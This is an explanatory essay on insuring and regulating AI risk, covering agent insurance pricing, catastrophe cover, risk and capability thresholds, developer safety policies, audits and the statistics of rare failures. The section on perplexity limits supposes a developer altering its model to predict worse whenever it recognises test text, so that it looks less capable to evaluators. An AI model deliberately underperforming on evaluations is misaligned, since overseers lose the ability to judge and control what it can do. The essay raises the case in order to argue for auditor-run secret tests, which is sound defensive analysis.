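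Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that insurers are sorting AI risks by type instead of accepting or rejecting them all. But they worked mainly from insurers' public descriptions, and an insurer that mentions hallucination on a product page may still refuse to pay a claim for it.

### Proposals for a larger market

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that if insurers cooperate, they could offer the largest companies billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which stands to gain from such a market. The co-authors include academics and employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers, and they don't all endorse every claim.

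One proposal is for insurers to pool their records of AI incidents and near misses. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims in this way, which helped them find out what was killing patients. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, and doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Monitoring equipment also improved in that period, so the shared data can't account for the whole fall in deaths.

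AI insurers may find it harder to repeat this success. A claim can take a year or more to influence an insurer's prices, and by then the client may be using a very different AI model. Developers also have little reason to report embarrassing near misses voluntarily, so the proposal includes a legal duty to disclose severe incidents.

A second proposal is to build catastrophe models like those that insurers use for hurricanes. Modellers would specify an event, such as a fault in a widely used AI model, trace how it spreads from client to client, and estimate the loss in the worst year in 100 or 250. Hurricane modellers have long records of storms, whereas the probabilities in a catastrophe model for AI would mostly come from expert judgement. Even without probabilities, an insurer can estimate how much it could lose from a single flaw. If 60 of its 100 clients use the same AI model and each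 could lose $20 million, one flaw could cost it $1.2 billion. It could then limit how many users of that model it covers.

For now, the proposal recommends excluding losses caused by failures of an AI model that the client gets from an outside provider. This would remove the $3.1 million premium in the earlier example but leave the payment company uninsured against the shared flaw. The company and its insurer might then argue over whether a loss came from the model or from how the company set up its agent. To settle the question, an investigator would need detailed logs and might have to rerun the same instructions through the model.

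Insurers could also require clients to meet a technical standard. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark of approval later became an informal condition for getting insurance. Several AI standards already exist. ISO 42001 requires companies to test for reliability but sets no pass mark, while AIUC-1 requires agents to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. AIUC maintains AIUC-1 and also works in the insurance market that would use it, so it has reason to prevent expensive claims but also to avoid making the standard so strict that customers go elsewhere.

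Insurers could also use test results to set the price. Test results describe the client's current system, whereas claims data average over many systems, some of them obsolete. If the payment agent handled 60,000 realistic test payments without an error, its insurer could be 95 percent confident that the error rate on such payments was below about 1 in 20,000. The insurer could offer a discount for this. Nuclear insurers give discounts of up to about 40 percent for good engineering reports. But no number of test payments would show how often criminals will try to take over the agent, which matters most for the $20 million theft.

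### Pricing an agent from its actions

An insurer could also look at what an agent does at work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes scoring every action in the agent's log, such as reading a file or deleting a record:

action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

Attribution is how clearly the evidence would show that the agent caused a loss. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero. The score for a whole task, R, is 60 percent of the average action score plus 40 percent of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. A formula then turns R into a probability of failure:

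p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

In the worked example, a coding agent takes ten actions to repair a program and convert a company's live database to a new format. Most of the actions only read files, but the conversion overwrites live records without a trial run and scores 0.621. This brings R to 0.29 and the probability of failure to 22.1 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium adds 5 percent to the expected loss, 30 percent of the 95 percent expected shortfall (which the study puts at $18,327), and a $50 fee:

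1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

The expected shortfall figure is too low. An expected loss of $6,453 and a 22.1 percent chance of failure mean that the average failure costs $29,200. The worst 5 percent of cases are all failures, so they must cost at least that much on average. The premium should therefore be at least about $15,600.

Either premium is far too high for one database job. The study estimates that a human review costs a typical software company $80, so a review before the conversion would pay for itself if it prevented little more than 1 percent of the expected loss. In the proposed system, an insurer would use logs of completed tasks to set prices, and a high score during a task would trigger a review before the agent could do any damage.

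On 25,000 simulated tasks, the average pricing error was $569 when prices were based on logs and $17,700 when everyone was charged the same price. But the simulation generated the agent's actions from a hidden probability of failure assigned to each task, and the prices were then evaluated against that same probability. The estimated probabilities were therefore bound to be informative, and their rank correlation with the hidden ones was 0.948.

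The score was much less informative on real logs. In 5,000 logs from coding agents, a failed task had a higher score than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A more complex statistical model reached 68 percent.

The researchers also used 1,000 of these real logs to test when a human should step in. Reviewing the riskiest 19 percent of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. The researchers assigned the dollar losses using their own rules because no insurance claims existed. Experts checked 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but can't show that the dollar amounts are right.

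Accurate prices also did not make the simulated insurer safe. With the 30 percent tail charge from the database example, premiums covered the year's claims and costs only 23.8 percent of the time. A 100 percent charge raised this to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The study concludes that insurers should cover agents only in defined roles with limited permissions, a condition the payment agent would meet. The study's reason is that an agent that can do anything leaves no comparable history for setting a price.

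### Can insurers regulate AI developers?

An insurer that sets conditions and charges more for dangerous behaviour does part of a regulator's job. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this reduces harm overall. Insurance can also increase harm through what economists call moral hazard, because a company that won't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Insurers counter this with deductibles, inspections, premiums set for each company and refusals to pay after gross negligence. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures and the insurers' other safety work outweigh the moral hazard.

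Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers can price AI risk well or set effective conditions. For years, insurers relied on annual security questionnaires, which clients often answered wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. An insurer that can't tell a secure client from an insecure one can't reward good security with a lower price. When insurers were competing hard for customers, they also struggled to insist on precautions. Trout cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or even encouraged clients to hide information that could be used against them in court. Insurance may also have made ransomware more profitable by helping victims pay.

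There is some evidence that cyber insurers help limit losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey of German businesses in which losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies and by about 250 percent across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Insurers would also find it harder to assess developers of advanced AI than ordinary businesses. An insurer can check fairly easily whether staff need a second password to log in, but nobody has a comparably simple way to check whether a new AI model will behave safely.

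One reply is that insurers can affect how much risky activity takes place without measuring how careful a client is. Trout gives the example of a driver, who can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles. An insurer can count miles much more easily than it can judge care.

The payment agent's mistakes cost suppliers $20,000 a year over 200,000 payments, or 10 cents per payment. If the company had to insure suppliers against these losses, its insurer could charge 10 cents per payment, plus expenses, without inspecting anything. The company would then stop using the agent for payments on which it saved less than the premium. Even if the right price were 15 cents, charging 10 would bring the company's use of the agent closer to the right level than charging nothing.

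This is a good argument for charging for AI use, but a flat charge gives the company no reason to make fewer mistakes per payment. Charging for use also works best when harm grows with something the insurer can count. The danger that a terrorist will use a stolen AI model to make a weapon has little to do with how many invoices the model processes, so a charge based on ordinary use would discourage much harmless activity and might barely affect that danger. Charging for each new, more capable model might work better, but the insurer would then need to judge how dangerous each model was, which was the original problem.

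Trout nevertheless thinks insurance could do the most good against catastrophic accidents, where customers and competition give companies too little reason to be careful. He favors a narrow legal requirement for the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialist insurer that they own together. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up an insurer of its own, since it would still bear the risk.

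### Paying for a catastrophe

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring this kind of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains how the American Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of damage from a nuclear accident. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The insurers and the industry can take on their shares because they know that someone else will pay for anything larger.

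Insurers seem to have judged nuclear risk quite well with few accidents to learn from. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and later experience showed that this was roughly right. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts this estimate with the government's figure of one per 20,000. But that figure, from the Reactor Safety Study, was for core melts. A serious incident need not involve a core melt, so the comparison may be unfair to the study. Nuclear insurers also sent engineers to inspect the plants, whose basic design changed far more slowly than AI does.

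After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also insured themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual have a strong reason to watch one another, because they all pay when one of them has an accident. AI developers could form a mutual to monitor one another and fund safety research that no single developer would pay for. It would have few members, though, and they use similar methods, so a problem that ruined one might also weaken the others when they had to cover its losses.

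Catastrophe bonds let insurers raise money from investors to cover claims. For example, an insurer might sell a $100 million bond that pays 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment. If a specified AI disaster happens, the investors lose their $100 million and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The price gives some information about the risk, since investors who want to be paid for taking it presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below 6 percent. But they would know far less about the danger than the developers do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before anyone bought the bond. In the cyber insurance market, such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover.

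The bond also has the same value whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $10 trillion, because investors can't lose more than they put in. Its price would be meaningless for a disaster that killed everyone, because no investors would be alive to bear the loss.

All private insurance has a version of this problem. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, roughly the direct health-related cost of COVID-19 in the United States according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 5 percent of the total. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It has no financial reason to buy cover for the other 95 percent.

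Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. If AI developers had the same private cover as the nuclear industry, insurers and an industry mutual would pay the first $13.5 billion of damages. Their expected cost would be $13.5 million a year, about 0.1 percent of the expected harm. A mutual with ten times as much money would raise that share to a little over 1 percent.

A state backstop would pay the victims but wouldn't by itself make the developer bear the cost. A free guarantee might make developers less careful. The government could charge for it, and Price-Anderson has brought in slightly more money than it has cost. In this example, the fee would have to be nearly $10 billion a year to cover the remaining expected harm. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the right fee would be nearly $1 billion. The government would have no market price to base the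 fee on, so it would have to estimate the probability itself.

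## Setting limits on risk and tying them to action

A developer that pays a fee for the risk it creates can go on creating it. Aviation and nuclear regulators instead limit the risk itself and expect companies to show that they are within the limit.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

American aviation regulators say a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes each aircraft flies every hour of the year. At that limit, an airline with 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would average one such failure about every 670 years.

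The limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. According to Europe's certification guidance for large aircraft, serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

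(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. A strict and successful limit can therefore be based on a rough accident record and a round number.

Nuclear limits vary more between countries. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A hundred reactors exactly at the core damage limit would average one damaged core per century. France's limit on core damage is ten times stricter. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a core melt, 1 in 20,000, would meet the American limit but not the French one, and the top of its range, 1 in 4,000, would meet neither.

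According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), British nuclear regulators use two limits. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The operator must therefore buy a safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

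In all these cases the regulator decides how much risk is tolerable, and the company has to prove that it meets the standard. The limits vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Differences in engineering are unlikely to explain this 100,000-fold gap.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Few weighed costs against benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did, but they borrowed their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

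### Dividing a limit among scenarios

American rules for rocket launches have limited the risk from several dangers in two ways. Regulators used to allow up to 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three causes: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast from an explosion. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100, but the new rule permits some launches that the old ones would have barred, such as one with a risk of 50 per million from debris and 5 from each of the other causes.

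A regulator could divide a limit on AI risk in the same way. Suppose it lets one developer's AI model add at most $60 million a year to the expected harm from crime. It divides $50 million of that among three scenarios and keeps the other $10 million in reserve for scenarios that nobody has modelled. The figures here are invented.

| Scenario | Added attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added expected harm | Share of limit |
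|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 500 | 10% | $800,000 | $40 million | $25 million |
| Fraud | 20,000 | 2% | $30,000 | $12 million | $15 million |
| Attack on a power grid | 2 | 0.1% | $4 billion | $8 million | $10 million |

Ransomware is well over its share. The developer proposes to check the identity of anyone who uses the model for hacking, and expects this to halve the number of added ransomware attempts:

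250 × 0.1 × $800,000 = $20 million

That is within the share, and the three scenarios now add up to $40 million. But ransomware stays within its share only if the checks stop at least 37.5 percent of the attempts. If they stopped only a third, ransomware would add about $26.7 million. The regulator could therefore have testers try to get past the checks with false documents before it accepts the developer's estimate. It should also watch the other scenarios. If the blocked criminals turned to fraud and made 6,000 more attempts a year, fraud would rise to $15.6 million and exceed its share.

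The power grid attack is within its share only because the limit uses expected harm. Its expected harm of $8 million a year comes from a 1 in 500 yearly chance of losing $4 billion. Many regulators set a separate limit for accidents that kill several people at once. If this regulator also capped each scenario's yearly chance of causing over $1 billion of harm at 1 in 10,000, the grid attack would exceed the cap by a factor of 20.

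Fixed shares make it easier for separate teams to work on separate dangers, and they stop one danger from using up the whole limit. They can also waste money, as the rocket example suggests, by forcing a developer to buy an expensive safeguard for one scenario when a cheaper one for another would reduce total risk by as much.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for cyberattacks that use an AI model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. It estimates that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

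They chose most of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. The calculation also scales with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But even at the bottom of that range, public access would exceed $1 billion. The exact percentage is weak evidence, but within their model the conclusion about public access doesn't depend on it.

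### Capability thresholds at the leading developers

AI developers mostly set limits on their models' capabilities rather than on how much harm the models may cause. The evaluator METR compared 12 published safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The three leading developers' policies differ widely on cyberattacks, as this comparison based on Anterola and colleagues' work shows.

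| Developer and date of policy | Threshold for cyberattacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws | Ability |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | With tools, the model can do this against many hardened critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack | Ability |
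| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Effect, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Not applicable |

In its earlier policy, Anthropic described the cyber abilities that worried it but left the exact threshold for later. It dropped the category in February 2026 but still tests for these abilities.

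A model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if few criminals could get access to it. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a limit on risk, but it does not specify how much harm counts as "severe" or how likely the harm must be. As a result, an outsider could not check whether a model had crossed the threshold.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that many thresholds across the industry depend on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and that it is often unclear whether the developer has a novice or an expert attacker in mind. A few policies are more specific. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft set one at a doubling of a hacker's productivity, but the company later removed it.

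Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its most numerical threshold for AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

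Applying the threshold still takes subjective judgement despite the numbers, because someone has to decide whether a model could do the researchers' jobs. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers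 pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

That argument is reasonable, since one company can't control the total risk, but accepting it weakens the link between limit and action. Some required actions remain fixed, such as filtering out requests for help with biological weapons, but the most demanding ones now depend partly on what rivals do. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it promises to delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

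Anthropic now also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Each report must cover the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic announced that these reports would quantify risk. But the headings in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use terms that cannot be compared with a numerical limit, describing the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calling severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely".

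Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check. Extra safeguards would apply once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so the best models had already crossed this threshold by April 2026.

To avoid reacting to a fluke, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, a single success is always enough, so the requirement adds no protection against flukes. The number of attempts matters much more, because a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. They rightly insist on fixing the number of attempts, and the computing power the model may use, in advance.

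### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers need both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold addresses what society cares about, and it can use the same unit for every danger, so people can see whether a company is much stricter about one than another. But risk estimates for AI are unreliable. Capabilities are easier to measure, though a capability threshold set without any estimate of risk could be far too strict or too lax. They therefore recommend setting the risk threshold first, using a risk model to find the level of capability at which a system would exceed it, and making most decisions by testing for that capability.

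In the ransomware example, the regulator might ask experts how much harm a model would add if it could solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose they answer $10 million for easy tasks, $18 million for medium ones and $40 million for hard ones. The share of $25 million falls between the last two figures, so the ability to solve hard tasks becomes the capability threshold, and any model that has it needs the identity checks. If the experts think the figure for medium tasks could plausibly be as high as $35 million, a cautious regulator would also require the checks for models that can solve only medium tasks. The developer then only has to test each model, without making a new risk estimate for it.

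A capability threshold can stop matching the risk limit it is based on. If criminals find a way to earn more from each attack, the harm at every level of capability rises and the old threshold becomes too lax, even though every test result is still correct. Somebody therefore has to recalculate the threshold regularly.

Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not be blocked automatically. This is reasonable when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. However, it also lets a company explain away an inconvenient result, which a limit set in advance should prevent. A company could keep some of that protection by deciding in advance who must approve an exception and requiring them to publish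 their reasons.

### Deciding whether a limit has been crossed

Most company thresholds are yes-or-no cutoffs, but the evidence about a model usually supports only a probability. In *Toward Risk Thresholds*, Jackson and colleagues propose calculating that probability with a Bayesian network, which links the causes of a harm and updates the result as evidence arrives. They would break each threshold into parts, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the malicious software, and estimate these from tests, incident records and expert opinion.

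An expert's opinion would count as an imaginary sample, and the more confident the expert, the larger the sample. Suppose an expert thinks that AI-written scam emails fool 30 percent of staff, and the analysts give this estimate the weight of 10 emails. In a trial, 12 out of 20 emails fool someone. The combined estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 50 percent. As more trial results come in, the expert's opinion affects the estimate less.

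The same logic applies to the limit as a whole. Suppose that before any tests, analysts see a 20 percent chance that a model would exceed the ransomware share. The model then completes a simulated break-in, which they would expect from 80 percent of models over the limit and 30 percent of models under it. The chance that this model is over the limit becomes:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

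If a security company then reports that criminals are using the model, and such a report is three times as likely for a model over the limit as for one under it, the chance that the model is over the limit rises to 67 percent. This assumes that the report is independent of the test result once the analysts know whether the model is over the limit. If the two are still related, the network needs another link to connect them.

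The developer still needs a rule for when to act. Waiting for certainty would be a mistake if the harm from acting too late is much larger than the cost of a false alarm. If unnecessary identity checks would waste $5 million, and leaving out necessary ones would cost $15 million, the developer should act once the chance of being over the limit passes

5 / (5 + 15) = 25 percent

Under this rule, the developer would add the checks after the simulated break-in, without waiting for reports of crime. If other people would bear most of the harm, the developer has a reason to understate the $15 million, so a regulator is better placed to choose the percentage.

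Jackson and colleagues expect the first useful networks to be small and to answer narrow questions. They use phishing to illustrate the approach and don't propose a definitive threshold. The network's main advantage is that a critic can dispute the 80 or the 30 percent directly, which they can't do when a company only announces that a model is below its threshold.

### How a moving baseline hides rising risk

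The ransomware limit applies to added harm, so it depends on the baseline used to measure that harm. Jackson and colleagues warn that many developers compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with a world without AI. Each model's added harm can then look acceptable while the total keeps growing.

Suppose the limit is $10 million of added harm per release, compared with the best model already available. A developer releases four models a year, and each adds $9 million. No release exceeds the limit, but after three years the models have added $108 million. If the limit had been $60 million above a fixed baseline, the seventh release would have exceeded it. A limit written as a percentage is worse, because the permitted increase grows with the total. Ten successive increases of 10 percent multiply the risk by about 2.6.

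Competition makes the problem harder to see. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and criminals could use either to cause $40 million of harm a year. If one developer withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds almost no harm, even though the harm would disappear if both withdrew. Koessler and colleagues foresee each company going further and justifying a reckless release partly by the reckless releases it expects from its rivals.

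A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know what difference that would make, so comparing it with existing models is useful. But somebody also has to be responsible for the total risk across the industry, and no single developer has that responsibility. A regulator could set a limit on the total and divide it among companies as well as scenarios.

Anthropic's policy deals with part of the problem. The company has to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in deciding to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. For advanced biological and chemical weapons, the policy suggests comparing a model's help with what people could do using the best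 AI of 2023. That baseline is fixed, though it will get harder to observe.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but not for likelihood. California's law covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and does not state whether a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 1 million chance of such a disaster is material.

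Developers fill this gap themselves, in the safety frameworks that both laws require large developers to publish. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework rather than a limit that applies to everyone, so a company that commits to a precise, strict limit runs a greater legal risk than one that promises to avoid "significant" increases. New York's law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which could supply some of the data that risk models lack.

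The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has stricter requirements for estimation. Signatories must model each major risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may give the estimates in words. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must define at least partly by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose systems, so existing standards don't settle what counts as the "state of the art" that the Code requires.

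None of the three sets a number for tolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose one, because the choice involves valuing lives and weighing harms to some people against benefits to others. Developers already make that choice whenever they release a model, usually without stating it.

### Who checks the developers

At the national level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments for outside checks on AI companies. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,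 which companies signed with President Trump in September.

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Internal controls also differ from a limit on risk. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Anthropic's policy already provides for this kind of procedural review about once a year.

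Substantive reviews are harder to arrange. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval, and they cannot stop a release.

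To check the ransomware example, an auditor would need to know how often the identity checks let impostors through, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues list these among the things outsiders can't verify without special access. They also note that no existing body could enforce a shared limit across companies. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can inspect a plant and withdraw its licence.

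### When the measure becomes the target

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n words,

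perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and it can keep falling after models have solved every task in a hacking test. But it is only a very indirect measure of harm. Koessler and colleagues say that the amount of computing power used to train a model, which is also easy to measure, is useful only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Perplexity could serve the same purpose, but a limit that decides whether a company may go ahead has to withstand much more pressure.

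Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Kaplan works for a competitor, but readers can judge the objections on their merits.

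A developer near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. It could alter the model to give half its probability to random words whenever the model recognised the test text. The probability of each correct word would fall from 1/8 to about 1/16, and perplexity would double from 8 to about 16, but the model would be just as capable in ordinary use. Auditors could make this harder by keeping the text secret and running the test themselves on the version that customers use.

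Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and secrecy would not solve this problem. A limit on perplexity would give even an honest developer good reason to spend more of its computing power on reinforcement learning. Its models would keep getting more capable while their measured perplexity stayed the same. The limit would therefore weaken the link between perplexity and ability that made the measure attractive.

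Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Using several measures helps because a developer then has to keep them all low at once, and it helps most when the measures fail in different ways. For example, perplexity and a second text-prediction test would both miss the effects of reinforcement learning, but a simulated break-in could reveal them.

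Companies can game a limit on estimated risk too. Koessler and colleagues warn that such a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and the uncertainty in AI risk models gives them wide latitude to do so. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario, so that none of them can easily push the total below the limit. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

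The company with the payment agent has the same problem on a small scale. Its manager can stay under the $75,000 limit by reducing the number of wrong payments or by recording fewer of them. An auditor could not tell which had happened from the company's records alone, but could by also asking the suppliers.

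## How small a probability the evidence can support

A limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is so low that no manufacturer could check it by flying aircraft and counting failures.

### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without a failure, and its unknown chance of failing is p each time. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

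(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The table applies the rule to two of the payment company's risks and to the aviation limit.

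| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer than 15 mistakes in 200,000 payments | 40,000 payments | About 10 weeks |
| The yearly chance of the $20 million theft is below 1 percent | 300 years | 300 years |
| An aircraft fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |

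The rule gives an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. But a system that meets the limit can easily fail to demonstrate it. At its estimated rate of one mistake in 20,000 payments, the agent is well within the limit of 15 mistakes a year, yet it has only a 14 percent chance of making 40,000 payments without a mistake. A single mistake raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the company would then need about 63,000 payments to support the same claim.

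### Two papers on software that must almost never fail

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests of software. A common method was to fix each bug as it appeared, measure how quickly the failure rate was falling, and extrapolate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied this method to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

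Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system will fail as often as a single version, which is more than 300,000 times as often as if the failures were independent.

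John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone.

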